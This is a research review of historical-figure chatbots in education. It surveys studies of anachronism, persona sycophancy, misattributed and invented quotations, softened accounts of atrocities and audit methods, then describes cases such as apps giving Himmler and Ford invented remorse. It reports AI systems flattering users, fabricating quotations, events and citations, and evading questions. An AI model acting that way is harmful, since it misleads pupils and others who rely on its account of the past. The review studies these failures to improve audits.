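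In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B restate its cutoff date and recall a few relevant facts, with their years, before answering. On 900 historical events that the model could date, this raised the share of cases in which it correctly treated an event as not having happened yet from 72% to 89.5%.

Hindsight is likely to affect a historical persona's tone and confidence. A chatbot playing Roosevelt in December 1915 might never mention that the United States entered the First World War in 1917, yet still talk as if everyone knew it would. *Chronologic* includes a test in which GPT-4o had to write a paragraph as a US Army engineer of 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. The model wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This mentions no later event, but it treats a question that was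 still open in 1861 as settled.

### Can a model write as if it were 1914?

A reply can avoid every later fact and still use later wording, which often brings later ideas with it. An 1888 medical textbook states, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." When Underwood and colleagues had a current model answer the same question about blood flow, it called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver", a phrase that is rare before 1960. The phrase also changes the claim, because "real cause" implies a single cause and "primary driver" allows for others.

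*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) is the most detailed study of this problem with human judges. The researchers first tested style by giving GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with the publication date, and telling it to continue in the same style. They then used another model, trained to estimate when a text was published, to date the continuations. It estimated that most came from the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one did not help.

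The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, entirely on books published between 1880 and 1914. They compared the estimated dates of its continuations with those of genuine passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure on which 0 means that two distributions are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006, while GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one sample passage and 0.350 with 20. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations from the period, and it did as well as GPT-1914, with a score of 0.002.

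Estimating dates is a crude test, because a text can have old-fashioned vocabulary and modern content. The researchers therefore picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently a century ago. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another was about beriberi, which many people blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. A third, from 1913, imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage and had three systems answer: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on other questions and passages from the set.

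Three experts each read 120 answers and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. A new group of experts then saw four unlabelled passages for each question, one from each system and one from a book of the period, and tried to pick the genuine one.

| Source of the passage | Judged plausible for 1914 | Chosen as the genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
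| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Books from 1905–1914 | not included | 56% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and it cost only $29.50. But the 80% in the first test is hard to interpret, because nobody measured how often the same experts would have rejected genuine passages. The figures may also overstate how well the models did, because the experts did not mark down giveaways such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20% of answers, depending on the model.

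The second test provides the missing baseline. If the experts had been guessing, they would have chosen each source about 25% of the time. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, so they could usually see a difference. When they were wrong, they had most often chosen the fine-tuned model's passage. They rarely chose the one from GPT-4o, which, like many persona chatbots, had only a prompt to guide it.

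All the experts in the first test found the judging difficult. After a practice round and discussion, they agreed on 79.4% of the answers. This is only moderate agreement, because most verdicts were "plausible" and the experts would often have matched by chance. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914. Attitudes were even harder to judge, and Underwood and colleagues ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, adds that nobody alive can describe social life before about 1930 from experience. Tests therefore can't rely on expert opinion alone and also have to compare a model's output with surviving texts. If specialists struggle to judge these replies, a pupil talking to a persona chatbot has little chance of noticing when one doesn't fit the period.

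Models have improved a great deal since then. *Chronologic*, published in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. On the questions that ask a model to write in a period voice, GPT-4o scored 26 out of 100, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, while genuine passages average 90. When GPT-6 writes in the style of a particular year, a program that estimates dates usually places the text within four years of the target, so its style is no longer obviously modern.

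The remaining fault is nearly the opposite. According to Underwood and colleagues, the newest models exaggerate whatever makes old prose sound old. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. The researchers conclude that the output is still "perceptible as pastiche". Current models that reason before answering can often detect the difference, choosing a genuine passage over their own poor imitation 71% to 84% of the time.

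Both studies asked for typical writers of a period rather than named individuals. A passage could be plausible for an American politician of 1915 and still contradict what Roosevelt thought.

### Models trained only on old text

GPT-1914 avoids anachronism in a different way. It was trained on no text from after 1914, so it has no later information to suppress. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens consider this the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. But GPT-1914 is tiny by current standards and writes less coherently than GPT-4o. The researchers did not include it in the tests with human judges.

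*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several larger models of this kind. Talkie, among the largest of them, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, which Wilkens dates to before 1931. In *Chronologic*, the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scored 32.9 for writing in a period voice, higher than GPT-4o but less than half of GPT-5.6's score. It also tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, possibly because more of its training text came from later decades.

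Turning a model trained only on old books into a chatbot can introduce modern influences, because the model has to learn to answer questions and the examples used to teach it may be modern. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that one historical model, GPT-1900, learned from answers written by a present-day model. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, learned from answers that stay close to the words of historical sources. Some compromise may be unavoidable because, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens point out, there are no authentic examples of a conversation between someone from the twenty-first century and someone from 1914.

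### Modern values and safety training

Companies train their chatbots not to produce hateful or dangerous text, often by having people rate answers and then training the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This is sensible for a general assistant, but many historical figures held views that would get a low rating today. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that such safety training can hide the prejudices historians want to study, and that a Victorian model without the period's racial and imperial assumptions would be useless for understanding them.

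The paper's evidence gives its argument only limited support. The paper compares word associations in a model trained on nineteenth-century text, where "progress" is linked to imperial domination, with those in a modern model, where it is linked to "improvement" and "machine". The modern model is a version of BERT, a type of model that does not normally go through this kind of safety training. The comparison therefore shows how modern text affects a model's associations, but provides little evidence about the effects of safety training.

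Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested more directly how well chatbots play unpleasant people. They had leading models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally into four moral levels, from heroes such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Other language models took points off when a reply did not fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed good people and egoists. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression.

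Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, and some models with especially strong safety training did badly as villains. That result fits their explanation, but scoring different characters can't isolate the effect of one stage of a model's training. If they are right, safety training would help explain why one app had Heinrich Himmler, a chief organiser of the Holocaust, express remorse, and why an Anne Frank chatbot avoided assigning blame for her death. Such softened portrayals may contain no false quotations or anachronistic facts, but they still give the figure an invented position and mislead people about what they might most need to learn from that figure.

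### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, a habit researchers call sycophancy, and a persona can make it worse. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah and Mishra, 2026) tested 275 personas on 13 small models. It measured how agreeable each persona was, then used 4,950 prompts designed to tempt the models into validating the user instead of being accurate. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic. The strongest correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading systems.

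In a history lesson, an instruction to be warm and encouraging could therefore change the views a chatbot expresses as well as its tone. If a pupil asks a chatbot playing Roosevelt to confirm that he always supported some modern cause, it may agree. It may also retract one of his views if the pupil objects, and how easily it does so depends partly on how the developer created the persona.

### Does the model represent the persona's beliefs as true?

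Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether playing a historical figure changes only what a model writes or also what it internally treats as true. They created personas for ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from particular periods. For each persona, they compiled two sets of false statements on the same topics, one that the person would have believed and one that the person would have rejected. Darwin's first set included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

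Their main instrument was a truth probe. When a model reads a sentence, it produces thousands of numbers at each stage of processing. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers distinguish true sentences from false ones, in this case from 800 of each. The researchers then applied it to the statements that Darwin and the others would have believed. To compare models, they put the results on a common scale:

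calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the probe's raw score for a statement, F is the average raw score for false statements, and T is the average for true ones. On the resulting scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If a model came to treat the aether as real, the score for the statement about it should move toward 1.

Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning both produced convincing characters. With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the figure every time. But neither method much changed how the model internally represented what is true. Fine-tuning raised the score for the personas' false beliefs by only 0.05. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on bad medical advice, which makes models express harmful views on unrelated subjects too. That raised the score for certain falsehoods, including denials of historical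 atrocities, by 0.28.

Open Character Training, a more intensive method, had an intermediate effect. Developers write a short description of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it further on self-descriptions written in character. The method raised the score for the personas' false beliefs by 0.124 in Llama and 0.089 in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

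The differences in behaviour were larger. The researchers had each persona assert one of its figure's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama personas stood by the belief only 14% of the time and used it consistently in later reasoning 35% of the time. After Open Character Training, those rates were 62% and 70%. The fine-tuned personas defended 65% of the statements that are true today and that people at the time also accepted, so they were not giving way on everything.

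Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. A statement's score did predict whether a persona would defend it, but the correlation was weak, at 0.21.

These findings don't measure historical accuracy. An actor can play Darwin well without believing in the aether, and a model that represents a belief as true can still be wrong about who held it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, generated the study's lists of beliefs, and a newer version checked them, so the personas did not necessarily match the figures' own writings. More intensive training might make a chatbot defend a view Darwin never held as firmly as one he did.

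The findings help explain why personas are unstable. The model keeps most of its modern knowledge while playing a role, so that knowledge can appear in its answers. When a fine-tuned persona retracts a claim, it often stays in character. A student who challenges a Darwin persona may then see it abandon a belief that the real Darwin never gave up, with no sign that the change came from the model. Open Character Training makes such retractions less common, but it creates another problem for classroom use, because the Llama personas that received it denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

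## How often do models get words and positions wrong?

There is no single error rate because published tests measure different things: whether models can identify who said a genuine sentence, whether the quotations in their answers are accurate, whether their accounts of events match what historians accept, and whether experts can tell their statements from a real person's. Error rates also vary greatly by model, as they do for invented references. Nobody seems to have published a large count of the quotations that chatbots invent for historical figures, so any estimate has to rely on tests of related tasks.

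### Naming the author of a quotation

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) presents AttriBench, a test of misattribution. The researchers drew two sets of quotations from a collection of 500,000. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 people, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Models recognise famous people more easily, so the researchers matched the groups for fame, which they estimated from the number of Google results for each name.

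They then gave each quotation to 11 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked the model to identify the author. The indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which the author wrote the quotation, which left the model free to name someone or not.

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about 25–27% of the first set and 21–23% of the second. Several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed below 10% on both.

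These scores don't distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that gives the wrong name. But Berman and colleagues also report how often each model named nobody, and the wrong names are what remains. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 named the right author of 13.0% of the quotations in the first set and named nobody for 57.8%. It therefore gave a wrong name for

100 − 13.0 − 57.8 = 29.2%.

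The same subtraction works for the direct prompt and for other models, such as Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model and prompt | Right author | Nobody named | Wrong name | Right when it named someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 13.0% | 60.3% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 57.8% | 29.2% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 11.0% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 34.4% | 49.2% | 25% |

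On the indirect prompt, Kimi-K2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on accuracy, but it gave a wrong name about half the time, compared with less than a third of the time for GPT-5.1.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that when GPT-5.1 named someone, it was right equally often with both prompts, although it gave a name in 87% of its answers to the direct prompt and only 42% of its answers to the indirect one. If it had been leaving out its lowest-confidence names, the names it gave in answer to the indirect prompt should have been more reliable. It may have left names out simply because the prompt didn't ask for them. Still, a name a chatbot volunteers deserves no more trust than one it gives on request. The counts are slightly rough because the software that produced them searches for anything resembling an author's name, so some of the "wrong" names may belong to people whom the answer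 mentioned for another reason.

All 11 models were more accurate on quotations by White men than on those by any other group in the first set. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 10 percentage points. Accuracy was lowest for quotations by Black women with both prompts. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47.1% of the quotations by White men and 63.9% of those by Black women. Berman and colleagues call this kind of omission "suppression."

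The cause is still unclear. Fame is not an obvious explanation, since the researchers matched the four groups for it. They also checked 3,188 of the quotations and found that the exact words appeared online with the author's name about equally often for all four groups.

A pupil who asks about a line by Lincoln will probably get a better answer than these results suggest. Many of the people quoted in AttriBench are little known. The researchers accepted anyone with at least 1,000 Google results, and accuracy rose with fame in every model. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and gave the models no web search. The quotations are only 5 to 30 words long, and some short sayings could have come from almost anyone.

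Another problem is that the answer key comes from a collection of quotations, and such collections contain misattributions. Berman and colleagues checked 200 quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author. They had already dropped any quotation that the collection listed under more than one name, which must have removed some doubtful cases. But a quotation that everyone credits to the same wrong person would have stayed in, and a model that named the real author would have been marked wrong.

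AttriBench also tests only attribution. The model never has to produce a quotation, so a model that identified every author correctly could still invent quotations from them.

In another experiment, Berman and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Here it added five quotations with their authors, always including the quotation in question, which made this an easy test of retrieval. With the direct prompt, the models were right almost every time. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author only 3.6% to 4.6% of the time in the first set, depending on the group, compared with 87% without the added text. Other models improved less. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15.1% of the quotations by White men and 25.6% of those by Black women. When the researchers added the words "mentioning the author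 if relevant" to the indirect prompt, every model scored nearly perfectly, so the failures that remained after retrieval had little to do with missing information.

### Checking the quotations in chatbots' answers

The closest thing to a direct audit of invented quotations comes from journalism. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists checked the answers against the sources cited. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

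The journalists found several of the errors that historians know from older misquotations. Gemini described Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" and put the phrase in quotation marks, but it was not in the source Gemini cited. A Ukrainian minister described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed the description to President Zelensky. In a statement about Turkey, the European Parliament said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity changed this to say that they "remain unmet". Both versions are unfavourable to Turkey, but the change turned a statement about the EU's rules into a verdict on Turkey's progress.

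Perplexity's answer to a question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham also included a section headed "Key Quotes", which contained two quotations. One reworded what a union leader had said. The other was attributed to a council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find it anywhere.

The 12% is the share of answers that contained a wrong quotation, not the share of quotations that were wrong. An answer with five quotations has five chances to contain an error. An earlier BBC study counted individual quotations, and Nieman Lab reported that 13% of those the assistants took from BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article. Because the two figures use different units, we can't use them to tell whether the assistants had improved.

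These results don't give a rate for historical figures either. All four assistants could usually consult a recent article containing the words they were quoting. A chatbot without search relies only on its training, which would tend to make it quote less accurately. On the other hand, a famous speech is repeated far more often than a remark by a council spokesperson, so a chatbot may reproduce it more accurately. The news study does show that assistants with access to sources still invent quotations and seldom decline to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions.

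*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) gives a few figures for newer models, though in a very different setting. It tests software that drafts education plans for individual pupils. Each model received interview transcripts and had to quote the parents' concerns word for word. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations exactly, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.4. The test covered only ten interviews, all in Chinese, and an inexact quotation may still have kept the parent's meaning. But even a model that is strong in other respects may not copy exactly from text it has been given.

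None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. *Chronologic* tested GPT-6 Astra, but on how well it imitates the prose of a period. Better imitation could make an invented quotation harder to recognise.

### False and softened accounts of events

A chatbot can misrepresent the past without using a false quotation. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) compiled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, most of them from the twentieth century. For each event, they wrote one summary of what scholars generally accept and one of a distorted version promoted by a government or political movement. They had a model write requests about each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a speech, then gave the resulting 5,500 prompts to five small and medium-sized models. Three other language models judged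 by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the accepted version.

With neutral prompts, between 10.6% of answers (Grok 3 mini) and 31.6% (Mistral 7B) failed this test. The judges then sorted the failures into four levels. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of them, depending on the model, fully endorsed the distorted version. These percentages are easy to mistake for shares of all answers, which would be much smaller. For GPT-4.1 mini, 11.5% of answers failed and 0.8% of those were full endorsements, so the share of all answers is about

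0.115 × 0.008 = 0.0009,

or roughly one in a thousand. For Mistral 7B it is about 1.3%.

Softening was far more common. Just over half of GPT-4.1 mini's failures, or about 6% of all its answers, mentioned the event but left out or played down the worst of it. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Another 3% or so of its answers showed false balance, treating the true and false versions as equally valid. Grok 3 mini had the fewest failures overall, but false balance made up 44.7% of them. Some of the false balance may come from the test itself, because one of the 11 formats asked for arguments on both sides of a disputed claim.

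Museum labels, social media posts, speeches and debates produced the most failures, while fact-checks and textbook chapters were among the formats with the fewest. A label has to fit into about 80 words, so it must leave something out, and a commemorative speech calls for a dignified tone. Persona chatbots may have the same problem because they also tend to give short, personal replies, but the study did not test them.

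The four-level scale measures how close an answer comes to a known distortion, so it does not capture events that a model invents. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, in what is now called the Kyshtym disaster. The Soviet authorities concealed it by saying nothing or describing a minor accident. When a prompt asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of that year, without naming it, one model made up a dam burst on 24 August that killed hundreds of people, which matched neither the explosion nor the Soviet version of it. The low rate of full endorsement on this scale therefore does not mean that models rarely invent events.

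As with quotations, models seem to do better on countries with more coverage. The failure rate was 11.4% for the 75 German events and 38.4% for the 50 from Guinea. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of English-language documentation may be one reason.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to push for the distorted version, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence against false accusations. The failure rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. Ortu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness in the models, which seems right for a textbook chapter that other people will read as fact. It is less clear that writing a distorted patriotic speech is a serious weakness, since the user knows what kind of text to expect.

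A persona prompt can amount to the same request. A chatbot playing a Soviet official in 1957 would have to deny or minimise the Kyshtym disaster to stay in character. An accurate portrayal would therefore give a false account of the event, and it would score lower than a less faithful one on a test of factual accuracy alone.

All these rates depend on the judges. The three judging models agreed on 77.7% of the first-stage verdicts, but gave the same level in only 59.2% of cases at the second stage. Five people also rated a sample of 30 answers, and the models' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. No professional historians helped write the summaries or judge the answers. Softening is probably much more common than outright endorsement, since this held for all five models, but the exact percentages are less certain.

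### Can experts recognise a real philosopher?

Invented positions are hard to score because a dead person can't say what they would have answered. An early experiment avoided this problem by testing a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was still alive and died in 2024. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Participants then saw all five answers to a question and tried to choose Dennett's.

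Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answers to ten questions from among a model's answers. They were right 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%. Ordinary participants, who were asked which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

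About half of the experts' choices, then, were words that Dennett never wrote. The experts were choosing which of five answers was most likely his, so this result doesn't show how often the model misrepresented him. A convincing imitation may express a view that Dennett held, one that he rejected, or one that he never considered. Schwitzgebel and colleagues measured whether a model can pass for a particular person, which matters for deception but is weak evidence about accuracy.

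Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the task would probably be harder today. But most persona chatbots rely only on a prompt, while this model was fine-tuned on Dennett's books. The poor result for ordinary participants is the more worrying one for schools, because pupils usually know less about a historical figure than the experts did about Dennett.

### Designing a better audit

An audit of historical chatbots could borrow from several of these tests. Researchers would first choose figures whose writings survive in a thorough, searchable edition, so that they can tell an invented quotation from a rare one. They should also sort the figures into bands by fame, because an average dominated by Lincoln and Churchill would hide errors about everyone else. Google result counts are a crude measure of fame, but they seem good enough. Berman and colleagues compared them with the number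 of times each name appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found correlations of 0.85 for one set of authors and 0.77 for the other. Some figures should have written in languages other than English, since translation makes a false quotation harder to detect.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses questions with a well-known source, questions with only an obscure one, and questions with none. Any reference a model gives for a question with no source must be invented. The questions with obscure sources help explain why models invent references. If the only problem is that a model can't retrieve the source, it should behave much the same whether the source is obscure or doesn't exist, so a clear difference would point to another cause.

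An auditor testing a Lincoln chatbot might ask about the survival of the nation, on which he said something famous, then about a subject he mentioned in a single letter, and then about one that his *Collected Works* don't cover. The absence of a source is less certain here than with references, because Lincoln may have said something that nobody recorded. A question about an event after his death, such as the Moon landing, removes that doubt, but a model can easily detect the trick, so a good audit would include both kinds of question. It should also ask about well-known misquotations, such as the line about courage on the Theodore Roosevelt banner, to see whether the chatbot corrects them.

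The wording of the questions also needs to vary, because asking for a quotation may prompt a chatbot to invent one. Auditors could ask for a quotation in one version of each question and for the person's opinion in another, then put both versions to an ordinary chatbot and to a persona.

A history audit should run its questions both with and without an explicit "unsure" option, because pupils rarely tell a chatbot that it may decline to answer. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which tested models on data protection law, offered this option with every question, so no model had to invent an answer. GPT-OSS-120B still fabricated 24% of the time.

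Next come the coding categories, which apply to each quotation or claim rather than to the whole reply.

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Genuine quotation | The words appear in a reliable edition or recording. |
| Altered quotation | A source exists, but the wording differs. The coder also notes whether the meaning changed. |
| Misattribution | The words belong to someone else. |
| No source found | The chatbot presents the words as a quotation, and a full search finds nothing. |
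| Supported position | The chatbot paraphrases a view that the record supports. |
| Invented position | The chatbot states a view as the person's own, and nothing in the record supports it. |
| Acknowledged gap | The chatbot declines to answer or identifies its answer as a guess. |

The label "no source found" is safer than "fabricated" because coders can overlook a source. Anachronisms need a separate mark because they can occur in both quotations and paraphrases. The auditors should report both the share of quotations that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error, which would avoid the confusion over the two news studies.

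Auditors have to decide what counts as a match before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose a rule that makes a chatbot look better or worse. In the test with parents' interviews, GPT-5.4's score rose from 46.9% to 59.4% when the researchers ignored differences in punctuation. Older texts add differences in spelling and capitalization.

Two people should code every item independently, without knowing which model wrote it. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading if most items are sound. Suppose that each coder marks 90% of items as sound and 10% as faulty. Even if they did this at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement observed (P) with the agreement expected by chance (C):

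κ = (P − C) / (1 − C).

If the coders agree on 91% of items, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa can be hard to interpret when one code is very common, so it is best to publish the full table of both coders' decisions.

Coders can also agree and both be wrong. To check for this, the auditors could mix in genuine but obscure quotations and see how many the coders fail to trace. The problem is not trivial, since some of the references Naser classed as invented turned out to be real.

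The last decision is how many answers to check. Suppose an audit finds no fabricated quotations in 300 answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of 300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a true rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with a perfect result. When an audit finds no fabrications, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

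| Answers, with no fabrications found | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An audit needs a separate sample for each band of fame. If the 300 answers are split equally among three bands, a model with no fabrications in one band's sample could still have a fabrication rate of 3% in that band. Comparing models takes even larger samples. An audit needs nearly 700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that fabricates in 10% of answers and one that does so in 15%.

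These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but answers about the same person are often correlated. A model that answers one question about Lincoln's letters correctly is more likely to answer others about him correctly. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per figure and r is the correlation between answers about the same figure. With ten figures, 30 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 answers are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate rises from 1% to nearly 4%. With 100 figures and three answers each, they are equivalent to 250. It is therefore better to spread the questions over many figures.

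Even a rate of 1% would matter in a classroom. If a chatbot fabricates a quotation in 1% of its replies and 30 pupils each receive ten replies, the chance that at least one pupil sees a fabricated quotation is about 95%, assuming the errors are independent.

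## What have historical-figure chatbots told students?

Nobody seems to have published an audit like this for a classroom product. Most of what we know about these products' answers comes from journalists and historians who asked a few questions, often on subjects where they expected trouble, and published the replies. These tests show what a chatbot told one person on one day, but not how often it gives such answers.

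Most errors in the published replies are false facts, invented positions or feelings (such as remorse), or evasions of questions the historical record could answer. Few replies contain fabricated quotations in the strict sense, perhaps because the testers seldom asked what a figure had said or written on a particular occasion.

### The Historical Figures app

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures Chat, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people from the past. Apple's App Store listed it under education, and according to Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate*, it was billed as appropriate for anyone over nine. It soon had tens of thousands of downloads.

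The app became notorious for its Heinrich Himmler chatbot. Bunk's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, an excerpt from a Washington Post story, quotes the chatbot's reply to a question about Himmler's legacy, which was that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had "come to regret the terrible acts" committed in his name. The regret is invented. The claim about his intentions is arguably worse, because it presents a genocide that Himmler directed as something that escaped his control.

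Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history, tried the app's Henry Ford chatbot. He began with Ford's antisemitism because he expected the app to handle it badly. One reply attributed Ford's reputation as an antisemite to "a few isolated incidents", which is false, since Ford had published numerous anti-Jewish articles. In another reply, which Cooper described to The Forward (*Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*), the chatbot said that the articles were wrong and "I deeply regret them." This reply is harder to classify because Ford did sign a public apology in 1927, while facing a libel suit, but historians have generally doubted that he meant it. A good answer would have mentioned both the apology and the doubts.

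Cooper also asked a chatbot of Fred Trump, Donald Trump's father, about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy. The chatbot accepted the question's false premise and described the game in detail.

Cooper thought the app should not be used in classrooms "in any form". The figures sounded to him as if they had all "hired the same PR consultants". He also complained that Adolf Hitler was available only to paying users, for 500 of the app's coins. The historian Ekaterina Babintseva of Purdue University objected more broadly that a chatbot obscures where its knowledge comes from and so teaches nothing about how historians construct their accounts.

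Chadda saw the app as a rough draft of an educational tool, and conceded to Rolling Stone that the underlying model's mixture of confidence and inaccuracy was a "dangerous combination". Every conversation began with a warning that it might not be historically accurate. Chadda told NBC News, according to NDTV, that he removed any response he detected as racist, sexist or hateful. This filter may have contributed to the apologies, because deleting Himmler's hateful answers makes him sound better than he was.

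Chadda also suggested that people are wrong to expect historical figures to be truthful. The real Himmler might well have lied about his crimes, but a pupil would need to know which statements were lies, and a general warning about accuracy doesn't identify them.

### Khanmigo's Harriet Tubman

Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its online lessons, was a more trusted source than a new app. Its chatbot Khanmigo, which runs on OpenAI's models, was mainly a tutor but could also play dozens of historical figures. According to the lifestyle site 21Ninety, they included Abigail Adams, Genghis Khan, Montezuma and Winston Churchill. On 16 July 2023 The Washington Post published its writer Gillian Brokell's "interview" with Khanmigo's version of Harriet Tubman, the abolitionist who escaped slavery and led others to freedom.

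Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* describes the interview as a test of whether the chatbot would capture Tubman's speech and spirit or produce an offensive impression or recycled Wikipedia text. The article found that programming limits kept the simulated figures from accurately portraying the real people.

The public objected more to holding such an interview at all than to particular mistakes in it, so getting every fact right would not have resolved the main objection. Many people called the interview unethical and exploitative, according to People of Color in Tech's *The Washington Post Published An Interview With AI Harriet Tubman* (2023), and Black Enterprise described many Black Twitter users as horrified.

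Tubman is also especially hard to imitate. She never learned to read or write, so her words survive only as other people wrote them down, often in their own style. A chatbot that plays her has to make up most of its phrasing.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had promoted these conversations as a way to practise argument. In a PBS interview, he said that students could debate federalism with James Madison. *Khanmigo*, a review by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, is more sceptical. It praises Khan Academy's approach to risk and its decision to limit the chatbot to chosen activities. But it calls the historical figures' replies "speculations at best", and warns that they could influence children's views of these people despite frequent reminders that the conversation is a simulation. Khan Academy's good reputation, the review adds, makes students less likely to check Khanmigo's answers, though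 the Historical Figures app had no such reputation.

### A Barack Obama who agreed with his critics

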